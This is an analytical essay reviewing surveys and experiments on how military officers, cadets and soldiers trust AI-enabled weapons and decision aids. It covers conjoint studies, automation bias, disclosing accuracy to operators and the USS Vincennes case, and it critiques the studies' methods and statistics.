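Even so, the average rating for fully autonomous systems was above the midpoint of the scale. Some of the officers' written comments were much harsher, and one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is". The ratings suggest the group as a whole was cautious about autonomy but did not reject it.

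The highest civilian death toll reduced average trust to 0.47, just below the midpoint. Officers also gave lower ratings to systems that killed more than about 20 civilians, regardless of how much the systems contributed to the mission. Several said they weighed civilian deaths against soldiers' lives. One would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers.

International regulation had a clear effect only in comparison with no regulation. Average trust was 0.67 under international rules and 0.66 under US rules, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lushenko emphasises international oversight, but the officers may have wanted somebody to oversee the system, whether international or American. Officers who thought Congress should approve military AI gave ratings about 0.14 higher. However, the evidence for this link was weak and Lushenko did not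 assign the opinion at random, so the result doesn't show that a vote in Congress would raise trust.

Officers' trust did not clearly depend on the platform or on which other country used the system. Lushenko had expected officers to trust AI more if China or Russia also used it, because they would fear falling behind. Some officers instead saw this as a reason to trust it less, and one pointed out that China might have developed countermeasures to a technology it had adopted.

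### What the ratings can show

The size of each effect in the table depends on how far the researcher varied that feature, so the table does not show that officers care almost three times as much about civilian deaths as about precision. One officer objected to systems that killed 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers, so the range for civilian deaths was evidently very wide. If the highest toll had been five, the effect would probably have been much smaller.

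The experiment may also understate the importance of precision. Lushenko varied precision and deaths independently, so a profile could describe a system with maximum precision that killed hundreds of civilians. The 0.11 is therefore the effect of precision with the death toll held constant. In a real war, better precision should also reduce civilian deaths, which would raise trust further.

Random combinations also produce some very odd systems, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. Lushenko admits this, but argues that they reflect the uncertainty of military planning. However, even an officer who is unsure how a relay will perform knows it is unlikely to kill anyone. Ratings of impossible systems count as much towards the averages as ratings of plausible ones.

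A larger problem is that some of the ratings may not measure trust. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one believes it will reliably perform as expected. An officer who gives a low rating to a system that kills 1,000 civilians may expect it to perform as the profile describes but think nobody should use it. The profiles also gave the system's results in advance, whereas an operator has to decide whether to use a system before knowing them. The findings on precision and control probably reflect trust in performance at least partly, while those on deaths and regulation may reflect approval more than trust.

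Whether a system meets the officers' demands also depends on how they are worded. One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" for strike systems without an accountable human. The missile-launcher detector described earlier almost meets that standard if it refers to accuracy across all vehicles. But if the officer meant that 95 percent of strikes should hit a real target, the detector falls far short, because most of its alerts are false.

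The officers' answers were fairly consistent. When Lushenko showed them the same scenario before and after the nine profiles, their ratings agreed 87 per cent of the time. But they were a convenience sample, people he could readily reach, and he wrote for West Point's Modern War Institute that they do not represent the US military. They had decades of service, and most were between 36 and 55. They rated systems on paper, without the anxiety or lack of sleep that officers face in a crisis. The survey also dates from October 2023, and both the technology and the armed forces' experience of it have changed a great deal since.

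Lushenko says his results contradict claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. But people can state sensible conditions for trusting a machine in a survey and still follow a bad recommendation when they are busy.

### Whether battlefield attitudes apply to the war room

Lushenko presents the experiment as evidence about strategic decisions, such as how to deter an enemy or end a war, but the scenario described a new technology that the Army used in battle. Officers' ratings of a precise drone may not show what they would think of software that advised the president to escalate.

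Lushenko replies that attitudes probably carry across the levels of war. Senior officers turn tactical operations into campaign plans that serve strategic goals, so he expects them to judge AI by similar factors at each level. He also cites a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, who he says drew on largely the same factors for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. But judging by its title, that study is about human augmentation, which means enhancing people's own abilities, so it is weak support for a claim about AI. Lushenko suggests that anyone still unconvinced should repeat his survey with explicitly strategic scenarios.

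Lushenko's own earlier work gives a reason to doubt the reply, because officers evidently distinguish between tactical and strategic AI. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment in the same two colleges and the same month. He randomly assigned officers to scenarios in which AI made tactical or strategic decisions, under human or machine oversight, and compared their answers with those of a group whose scenario specified neither the level of decision nor the type of oversight. Under machine oversight, support was about 6.5 per cent higher than in the comparison group for tactical AI, but 18.3 per cent lower for strategic AI.

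Officers may well care about similar things at every level, since generals presumably also care about accuracy and civilian deaths. But how much each factor matters could differ a lot. An officer might accept full autonomy in a system that intercepts missiles and reject it in one that recommends starting a war. The numbers in the 2026 paper are therefore a better guide to battlefield systems than to strategic advice.

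### Supporting a system without trusting it

Officers in the 2023 experiment supported tactical AI under machine oversight more than any other kind, yet they trusted it significantly less than they supported it. Their trust fell most for strategic AI under machine oversight, by 18.8 per cent relative to the comparison group. It fell by 10.5 per cent for strategic AI under human oversight.

Lushenko thinks officers may feel obliged to back forms of warfare they do not believe in. In the podcast episode *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, which also features Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, he blames military culture. He argues that senior leaders say AI will change war and the force needs it to stay ahead of its enemies, and officers learn to support it whatever their private doubts.

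A less worrying explanation is that an officer could reasonably support buying a system while distrusting it. If a unit currently identifies 70 per cent of targets in time and a new system would identify 80 per cent, the officer could support it because it would be an improvement, but distrust it because it would still miss one target in five. Officers may also have thought that faster targeting was worth some unreliability, as Lushenko suggests. Ratings of trust and support alone cannot separate these explanations, and both could be partly right.

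Fear of falling behind could widen the gap. A general might reason that the United States must adopt a system because China has, even though China's adoption does not make the American system more accurate. Lushenko found higher trust among officers who thought that other countries' adoption of AI compelled the United States to follow, but he only measured this belief and did not vary it. When he randomly varied the adopting country in the conjoint experiment, the choice of country made no clear difference to trust.

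A defence ministry that surveys its officers about a new system should ask separately whether they want it and whether they expect it to work. If the ministry asks only whether they want it, it may buy a popular system that crews spend much of their time checking.

### Younger officers and allied forces

*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) examines the common assumption that younger service members will trust AI more because they grew up with computers. Lushenko says in the podcast that he and Sparrow found cadets could be trained to trust and support tactical AI under machine oversight about as much as they already trusted AI for strategic decisions. He suggests that the cadets’ attitudes may owe as much to learning as to having grown up with the technology.

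In November 2023, Lushenko also ran the conjoint survey with nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, a programme at US universities. The cadets gave more than 4,000 ratings. According to the article for the Modern War Institute, which also appeared as *Trust but verify* (2024), they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly those that contributed most to the mission.

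That willingness may reflect different priorities rather than a higher opinion of the machine. The formula for when to act on an alert requires a lower probability that the alert is right as a missed target becomes worse relative to a false strike. A cadet and a colonel could agree that 70 per cent of a system's alerts are right but disagree about whether that is enough, because the cadet puts more weight on winning the battle. Teaching the cadet the system's error rate would not settle the disagreement.

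Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, warns against deferring to young people's views of technology just because they are used to it. Familiarity might bring understanding, but it might also stop people from noticing risks that worried their elders. Researchers have separately tested whether cadets follow wrong advice more readily than civilians, in a study of 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public (Defense One, 2026).

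Trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy were more reluctant in a 2019 survey by Galliott and Wyatt, described in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* reports that 800 trainees considered joining a combat team that included robots. Most were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with the robot when it had the most ability to think and act on its own.

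The Australian and American results are compatible. Galliott and Wyatt asked about serving beside machines that could use force independently, whereas Lushenko's cadets rated many kinds of system, some of them harmless. The Australians also answered four years earlier. Willingness to deploy is also different from trust, since a trainee might refuse to serve beside a robot she considers perfectly reliable because she thinks only humans should decide to kill.

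In a more recent survey, *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen (2026) found that officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as humans remained involved in decisions. They surveyed 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025, about 69 per cent of those invited. Most had served for ten to fifteen years.

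Officers were asked whether they could rely directly on an AI-generated picture of a battle across several domains, such as land, air and cyberspace. Many would do so only if the system had passed enough tests, had proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. In Lee and See's terms, these officers wanted evidence of both performance and process. Some thought AI might already make fewer mistakes than a single person, while others expected to trust it only later.

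By autumn 2025 the Finnish officers had become noticeably more opposed to limiting AI to routine data collection. Most of the 2025 group thought the armed forces should use AI as widely as possible, and they argued that restrictions would give the enemy an advantage. That argument could persuade an officer to support AI in general while still doubting a particular system. The change also shows how quickly military opinion can move, although some of it may reflect differences between the students, who changed each year.

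### A questionnaire for AI-enabled weapons

In 2023 the Pentagon established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of showing that AI systems are safe, reliable and trustworthy before troops receive them. As part of that effort, an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey began developing a trust questionnaire for AI-enabled weapons. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*.

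The Army researchers thought that existing scales, including Jian and colleagues' and TOAST, were too general. Their developers had mostly tested them on civilians or on young service members with little operational experience. None of those people had to worry that a machine would give away their position or shoot someone on their own side. The researchers wanted questions about the specific ways a weapon can fail a soldier in battle.

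The team consulted experts at West Point, including a major and a sergeant first class, to choose the questions. The questionnaire asked soldiers to choose between an AI system and a fellow soldier, or "battle buddy", for actions that could lead to deaths. These included staying hidden, avoiding friendly fire, giving covering fire, protecting a flank and carrying out orders to kill without close supervision. Soldiers answered five-point, true-or-false and open questions.

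The team collected data from 114 soldiers at six events. Thirteen fought a tabletop war game, ten watched live demonstrations of drones and 26 used simulated weapons in a virtual environment. Another 18 took part in mock battles, 23 tested new equipment in platoon exercises and 24 trained with an armed drone or an armed four-legged robot at a live-fire event. The team also followed some of the soldiers for a month with cameras and audio recorders.

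They then ran a factor analysis on the answers from the virtual environment, the mock battles and the equipment tests. This method looks for groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, which may indicate a shared underlying attitude. It produced four factors:

- how well the device functioned and followed the mission plan
- how negligent or dangerous it was
- how it compared with a soldier
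- a group of positive questions about trust that, oddly, counted against the factor they belonged to

The first two factors make sense for a weapon, because a crew could believe that an armed drone will complete its mission and also fear that it will hurt one of them. The fourth is a warning sign, because questions about trust should contribute positively to a measure of trust. Mezzacappa and colleagues accept that this version may not measure trust clearly, and they attribute this partly to confusing questions, including ones that asked two things at once. The three events also involved only 67 soldiers, which is few for a factor analysis.

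The comparison with a battle buddy may be part of the problem, because a soldier who thinks of an armed robot as equipment may find it strange to choose between the robot and a friend. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a companion survey of more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, found that they did not see these systems as possible teammates or substitutes for human fighters. They expected the machines to make units more lethal and help soldiers survive.

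To tell whether soldiers' trust is calibrated, the team also has to compare their scores with how well the weapons work. The live-fire event could have allowed this comparison, because researchers assigned 18 soldiers to groups whose drones performed with different levels of success. The exercise ended when all three drones broke. The armed robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators aligned its sights and finished a round of practice. The 2025 paper gives no trust scores from the event.

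The companion survey suggests that such failures matter a great deal to soldiers. They worried about breakdowns, weather, battery life and network connections, and they judged the whole weapon rather than its AI alone. An excellent target recogniser is of little use to a soldier if the battery is dead. Developers who measure only the AI's accuracy could therefore overestimate how much soldiers will trust the finished weapon.

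In written answers, the soldiers wanted the system to tell friend from foe at least 90 per cent of the time. Some wanted 100 per cent accuracy for friendly forces and civilians, and no chance of friendly fire. But when they were asked how confident the AI would have to be before they acted, their average answers ranged from 70 to 80 per cent. If the AI's confidence scores were calibrated, a soldier who acted at exactly 75 per cent would be wrong one time in four.

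The two sets of answers may conflict less than they appear to, because Mezzacappa and colleagues asked about several stages of an attack, and looking more closely at a possible target requires less certainty than firing at it. By the earlier formula, a threshold of 70 to 80 per cent implies that acting on a false alarm is about 2.3 to 4 times as bad as ignoring a real target. That ratio is plausible for some decisions, but a soldier who tolerates no friendly fire could hardly accept it for the decision to fire. The confidence questionnaires had only 22 and 10 respondents, too few to base a weapon's requirements on.

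### Whether the machine matters most

Lushenko's experiment varied the system and its circumstances, so it cannot show whether trust depends more on the machine or on the person using it. Researchers have tried to answer that question with meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), Hancock, Billings and colleagues divided the possible influences on trust into characteristics of the robot, the human and the environment. They found 29 studies and could use 10 to analyze correlations and 11 to analyze experiments.

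The robot's characteristics, especially its performance, influenced trust most. The environment had a moderate influence, and there was little evidence that the human's characteristics mattered. The average correlation with trust across all factors was 0.26, which corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variation in trust. In the experiments, changing a factor shifted trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, a fairly large effect.

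Finding little evidence that people's characteristics affect trust is not strong evidence that they don't, especially with so few studies. Later reviews did find such effects. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, a study of robots in physical therapy, summarises two of them. Schaefer and colleagues found that users' characteristics affected trust in automation. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, an updated meta-analysis by Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021), again found that the robot mattered more than the person, but this time also found significant human factors, such as satisfaction with the interaction.

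Satisfaction is hard to classify as a human factor, because people tend to be satisfied with a robot that works. If researchers count satisfaction as a characteristic of the person, they attribute some of the robot's influence on trust to the person. Past experience is hard to classify for the same reason, since it depends partly on the systems people have used. Neads, Farrell and Galbreath (2023), in *Evolving towards military innovation*, found that Australian Army officers' attitudes to automation were rooted in their shared experience of the army's existing digital programmes.

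The ranking also depends on what the researchers varied, as it does in a conjoint experiment. If a study compares a robot that works with one that constantly fails, and all the participants are students of similar age, the robot will seem to matter far more than the person. A study that gave the same fairly good robot to cadets, colonels and drone pilots might find the reverse. The general finding that performance matters is convincing because so many kinds of study support it, but the exact order of the three categories is much less certain.

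Laboratory studies rarely reproduce the danger of combat. In work that Lushenko cites, Macdonald and Schneider found that soldiers who help direct air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings. If the preference is real, a soldier's confidence in the same aircraft can rise or fall with the risk to friendly troops.

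*A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human–robot interaction* examined whether exposure to risk changes what builds trust. It recommends that researchers focus on improving a robot's performance where users are unsure how reliable it will be. This advice is sensible, but the statistical support for it is weak. The model that compared kinds of vulnerability showed no significant difference between them. Only a model that considered each kind separately gave a significant result, which does not show that one kind matters more than another.

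The organisation around an operator is even harder to fit into these categories. Balis and O'Neill argue that better performance and clearer explanations will not be enough to build trust in military AI unless armed forces also change their organisation and command structures. For example, an officer may believe a planning aid is accurate but hesitate to use it because she doesn't know who will answer for a bad plan. A more accurate aid would make a bad plan less likely, but she still wouldn't know who was responsible for one.

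## What operators expect before they rely on a system

A performance expectation is what an operator believes, before a given use, about how well a system will do, which can differ from what the operator requires of it. The soldiers who spoke to the Picatinny researchers required a weapon to distinguish friend from foe at least 90 per cent of the time, but they may have expected a real weapon to do much worse. Expectations matter most on the first mission, when the operator has not yet seen the system work. An operator who expects too much may follow bad advice, and one who expects too little may never use the system long enough to find out that it works.

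### Where expectations come from

Operators often hear about a system before they see it. A gunner whose friends in another battalion call a target recogniser useless will expect little from it, even if those friends used last year's version in different terrain. A briefing from an instructor or the manufacturer is usually more detailed, but the manufacturer wants to sell the system. A test result is more specific than a briefing, but it covers only the cases the testers used.

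Operators also have general beliefs about machines. Some people assume that a machine should do its job without error, and judge its mistakes more harshly than a colleague's. Researchers call this belief the perfect automation schema, and it can make trust collapse after a single mistake.

Two hypothetical soldiers are given a new target recogniser. The first is 95 per cent sure that it never errs and allows a 5 per cent chance that it is no better than a coin toss. The second allows the same 5 per cent for the coin toss, but is 95 per cent sure that the recogniser is right nine times out of ten. Both then see it make one mistake. The first soldier has to conclude that it is no better than a coin toss, because a perfect machine could not have made the mistake. The second soldier's confidence that it is right nine times out of ten falls only to 0.95 × 0.1 / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about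 79 per cent.

Both soldiers began with high expectations, but only the first assumed that a good machine never fails. Similarly, Merritt and colleagues (2015) measured high expectations and all-or-nothing thinking about automation separately, and found that people who thought in all-or-nothing terms lost more trust after an aid's errors. High expectations alone were not associated with a greater loss of trust. An instructor therefore doesn't need to understate how good a system is, but should tell the crew that it will make mistakes.

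### The first visible mistakes

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) studied what happens when people see an automated aid fail. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma viewed slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and decided whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. The aid also gave its answer.

At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not warrant them.

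An explanation probably helps because it gives people a reason for the error other than a broken aid. But a soldier who learns that an aid sometimes mistakes shadows for people still doesn't know whether this happens on one slide in 100 or one in three. A briefing would be safer if it gave the error rate as well as the cause, and described signs of trouble that the soldier could recognise in the field.

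The participants were students looking at slides, so the studies can't show how soldiers under fire would react. However, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) cites experiments from 2002 and 2015 that found a similar reaction in civilian tasks. People stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperformed human judgement.

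### Telling soldiers how reliable an aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested disclosure in a combat identification task. In the aid they simulated, an interrogator on the soldier's rifle signals a transponder on the helmet of every friendly soldier. A reply identifies the target as a friend. If there is no reply, the aid reports "unknown", and the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. How much a soldier should rely on an "unknown" therefore depends on how often such targets are hostile, which changes with the mix of people on the battlefield.

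The 24 participants did the task with and without the aid, whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of them how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how the aid changed each participant's response bias, their general readiness to shoot or hold fire when the evidence is unclear. Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out themselves.

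Participants who believed the aid was reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. Yet their belief about its reliability did not correlate with their reliance. The study had only 24 participants and could easily have missed a modest correlation, but the result suggests that an operator can know how reliable an aid is and still not act on that knowledge.

Armed forces may not want to tell soldiers how reliable a system is. Jamieson told Motherboard's *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot* that people would not disclose this information because it is sensitive. His group therefore advised designers on how effective an aid must be before it helps a soldier. An enemy who knew what a recogniser misses could exploit it, but the soldier using the recogniser needs that information more than almost anyone, and a force could brief its own troops without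 publishing the figures.

### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

A crew that receives an accuracy figure will soon have its own impressions to compare with it. In three experiments with almost 3,800 online participants in total, Yin and colleagues examined how people combine the two. Participants read about a speed date and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change their answer.

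In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that the model had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of earlier cases, and gave others no figure. The figures were true, because the researchers had built models with these accuracies on a test set of 500 people. But they chose the 40 cases in the experiment so that every model made identical predictions. After 20 cases, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80 per cent.

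Before this feedback, participants who were told the model was 90 or 95 per cent accurate followed it more often than the others. The stated accuracy explained about 6 per cent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it, and 1.4 per cent after the feedback. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, although this is weak evidence about life-and-death decisions.

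Participants who received no figure behaved much like those who had been told 60 or 70 per cent, so they evidently did not assume that the model was perfect. Dzindolet's students, by contrast, started with a high opinion of their aid. The difference may be that people think machines are better suited to spotting a soldier in a photograph than to predicting romance. If so, an operator's expectations of a new system depend on the task, and a crew in one headquarters might expect too much of a recogniser and too little of a planning aid.

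The feedback generally made people follow the model more, even when they had been told it was 95 per cent accurate and then saw it score 80 per cent. Only 3.4 per cent of them had done at least as well as the model on the first 20 cases. Yin and colleagues think that people mainly compared the model's score with their own, and they suggest asking users to try a task unaided before using a model. An army could have crews label images by hand before they see the recogniser's answers. The comparison would be fair only if the images resembled those the crews will see in the field.

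The other experiments varied how often participants saw the model get cases right. When it was right on all 20 cases, people told it was 90 per cent accurate still followed it more than those told 60 per cent. When it was right on only 55 per cent of cases, this difference disappeared, though people told 90 per cent still followed it more than those told 50 per cent. In the third experiment, the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases affected how much people followed it on the next 20, even though all participants saw the same predictions for those later cases.

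An operator can reasonably discard a stated accuracy figure after a very poor start. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right less than once in 10,000 sets of 20. But it would get 16 or fewer right about 13 per cent of the time, so an observed 80 per cent is only weak evidence against a stated 90. If the new cases are like the test cases, combining 450 correct out of 500 in testing with 16 out of 20 new cases gives almost 90 per cent. An operator who cut the estimate to 80 would be giving 20 cases more weight than 500, which makes sense only if the conditions have changed.

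### Whether a better briefing is enough

Many systems also display their confidence in each answer. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that a model's confidence affected how accurate people believed it to be. But whether people followed the model generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy, especially once they had seen it perform.

Making the accuracy figure easier to understand does not necessarily help either. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) explained a system's accuracy by comparing it with something familiar. Good analogies helped people understand the figure, but better understanding did not necessarily improve how they relied on the system or their joint performance with it. This agrees with the weak link between belief and reliance in the combat identification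 study.

One reason may be that operators can't tell from an overall figure which answers to doubt. In October 2025, Ventura and colleagues compared five ways of introducing their skin-cancer classifier. One group saw no examples, and three others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. The fifth group also saw how rotating or blurring an image could change the result. Only this disclosure of the model's limitations reliably affected calibration, and only when participants judged individual predictions rather than the system as a whole.

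Even that briefing explained substantially less of the variation in participants' judgements than the particular set of images they saw. Their calibration also did not steadily improve over the 15 cases. They saw no correct diagnoses as they went along, so they had little to learn from. A military analyst who rarely finds out what was really at a location has a similar problem.

### Tested by whom, and with what result

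Operators are often told only that a system has been tested, with no figures on how it performed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) measured the effect of such a description on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten rounds under time pressure.

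In most of the ten rounds, respondents gave an answer, received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still in testing and training. They also randomized whether the advice was right.

Respondents changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With other factors held constant, describing the AI as extensively tested raised this rate by only 1.7 percentage points, about half as much as making the aircraft harder to identify. Respondents switched most often when the advice came from a well-tested human. But when the adviser was still in testing, they were more likely to switch for an AI than for a human, so they seem to have expected more of the AI at that stage.

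Horowitz and Kahn also expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it too much. In their model, the chance that people would change their answer on AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent in the middle and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. They interpret this as aversion to AI among beginners, over-reliance among people with some background and more appropriate use among those with the most.

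The curve shows only how often people changed their minds. It counts switching to correct advice the same as switching to wrong advice, so if knowledgeable people switch less often, that could mean better judgement or stubbornness. There is also little data at the top of the scale, since only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

### The West Point experiment

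In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

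The cadets were enthusiastic about AI but expected less of it than the public did. Among cadets, the share who agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans was 6.9 percentage points smaller than the share who disagreed. Among the public, it was 26.6 points larger. The two groups had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), so comparing only those scores would have missed a large difference in what they expected.

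| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer when adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed answer when adviser was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed answer when adviser was a human | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
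| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when their adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. The public hardly distinguished between the advisers. The cadets' approach is more sensible, since how extensively an adviser has been tested is a better guide to its likely accuracy than whether it is a machine.

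Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets' trust as better calibrated, but the cadets' response to the description of testing can't show that. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct, so the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate than the others, and cadets gained nothing by preferring them. The description also covered only how much testing a system had undergone, and a system can be tested extensively and fail most of the tests.

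The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. The text may count only some of the rounds or some kinds of switch, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Cadets switched less often by either count, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### What the error rates count

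The researchers measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could check the answer by eye. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 such rounds (3.9 per cent in the table) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

Those totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. A separate statistical model used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. It predicted that cadets would follow the wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. These rates are about twice as high as the totals because about half of the advice was wrong. They are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often people will follow the software when it is wrong.

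The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. According to the paper, they cover rounds in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. Random advice on a two-way choice would do that only half the time, so the totals should be about half the number of rounds with AI advice. But the cadets' total of 516 is very close to the full number, which would be about 524 (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and an AI adviser in four of the nine experimental conditions). The public's total also matches the full number of rounds with AI advice.

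The 45 per cent therefore probably includes people who had no reason to switch because they were already right and the advice agreed with them. If so, the figure greatly overstates algorithm aversion and could also hide a difference between the groups.

As a rough illustration, both groups would have kept their first answer in about 90 of every 100 rounds with correct advice. If cadets were already right in 77 of the 100, as in the practice rounds, they rejected the advice in 13 of the 23 rounds where it could have helped (57 per cent). If the public were already right in 52, they rejected it in 38 of 48 (79 per cent). These are not estimates of the true rates, because accuracy in the timed rounds may have differed from practice, but they make the paper's finding that both groups were equally averse to algorithms doubtful.

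### Did training make the difference?

The public sample's practice score of 52 per cent is close to what guessing between two answers would produce. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even from a machine of unknown quality. Some of the automation bias reported in the paper may therefore be a reasonable response to not knowing the answer, or may have occurred because online respondents made less effort than the cadets.

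A clear gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores. Five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, though, since a person who guesses every time has an even chance of getting at least three right. On the other hand, the cadets' greater skill probably gave them more opportunities to be misled, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right.

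Timing is another difficulty, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is convincing, but the second is less so, because chatbots became widely available between the surveys and many people have since seen an AI give a fluent wrong answer. The groups also differed in nationality and sex, and 72 per cent of the cadets were men.

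The cadets probably did resist wrong advice better than the public sample, but there is only weak evidence that West Point's training was the reason. In the statistical model, neither background in AI nor attitudes towards it significantly predicted who followed wrong advice. General military training, the academy's selection of students or diligence could all explain the result. A better test would randomly assign cadets to take an AI course either before or after the task.

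In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole. The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias. Respondents always answered before receiving advice, so they could not make the error of failing to act because the system gave no alert, as a drone analyst could.

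### The USS Vincennes

Kahn and colleagues cite the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of algorithm aversion. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of this account. Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a type of code that both civilian and military aircraft use, but crew members reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator had briefly seen a code associated with military aircraft, which probably came from another plane at the airport Flight 655 had just left.

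The system had correct data that should have raised serious doubts about the attack. The crew misread or misreported the altitude and combined it with a misleading code, in the few minutes they had and while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The investigation does not describe them overruling a label that read "civilian airliner". The investigators thought that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit what they already expected may have played a major role.

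The crew expected an attack by an F-14, and that expectation led to the fatal error. This account doesn't imply that they distrusted Aegis. Knowing how accurate its altitude readings were would probably not have helped them unless someone had also compared two readings and noticed that the aircraft was climbing. The case is good evidence that an expectation can override correct data, but poor evidence that operators distrust machines. In the loss of the British Tornado in 2003, by contrast, the Patriot system itself misclassified the aircraft, and the Patriot crew had little information to contradict it.

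### What people expect of language models

A target recogniser does one job, so an operator can form one expectation of it, or perhaps one for each kind of target. A language model can summarise reports, translate intercepts and draft plans, and nobody can test it on every request a headquarters might make. Staff have to guess how well it will handle a new one from the tasks they have seen it do.

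For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people learning whether a model had answered one question correctly and then predicting whether it would get another right. People's predictions followed consistent patterns, but the models' successes did not always match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

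A stronger model can be right less often in use than a weaker one, because its successes encourage people to use it more widely. People might use a weak model only for simple questions, where it is right 95 per cent of the time. A stronger model might be right on 98 per cent of simple questions and 70 per cent of hard ones. If people trust it equally with both and ask the same number of each, it will be right 84 per cent of the time, although it is better than the weak model at both kinds of question.

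The models in that study, such as GPT-4, are long out of date, and newer ones fail on different questions. People's habit of assuming that success on one task means success on another has probably changed less. The assumption is often right about people, since an officer who can plan a division's logistics can almost certainly add up fuel loads. It is less safe with a model because, as Fithian found, tasks that take people longer are not always harder for a model.

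The way a model writes can also raise expectations. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Explanations that reflected the model's uncertainty narrowed the gap between perceived and actual accuracy.

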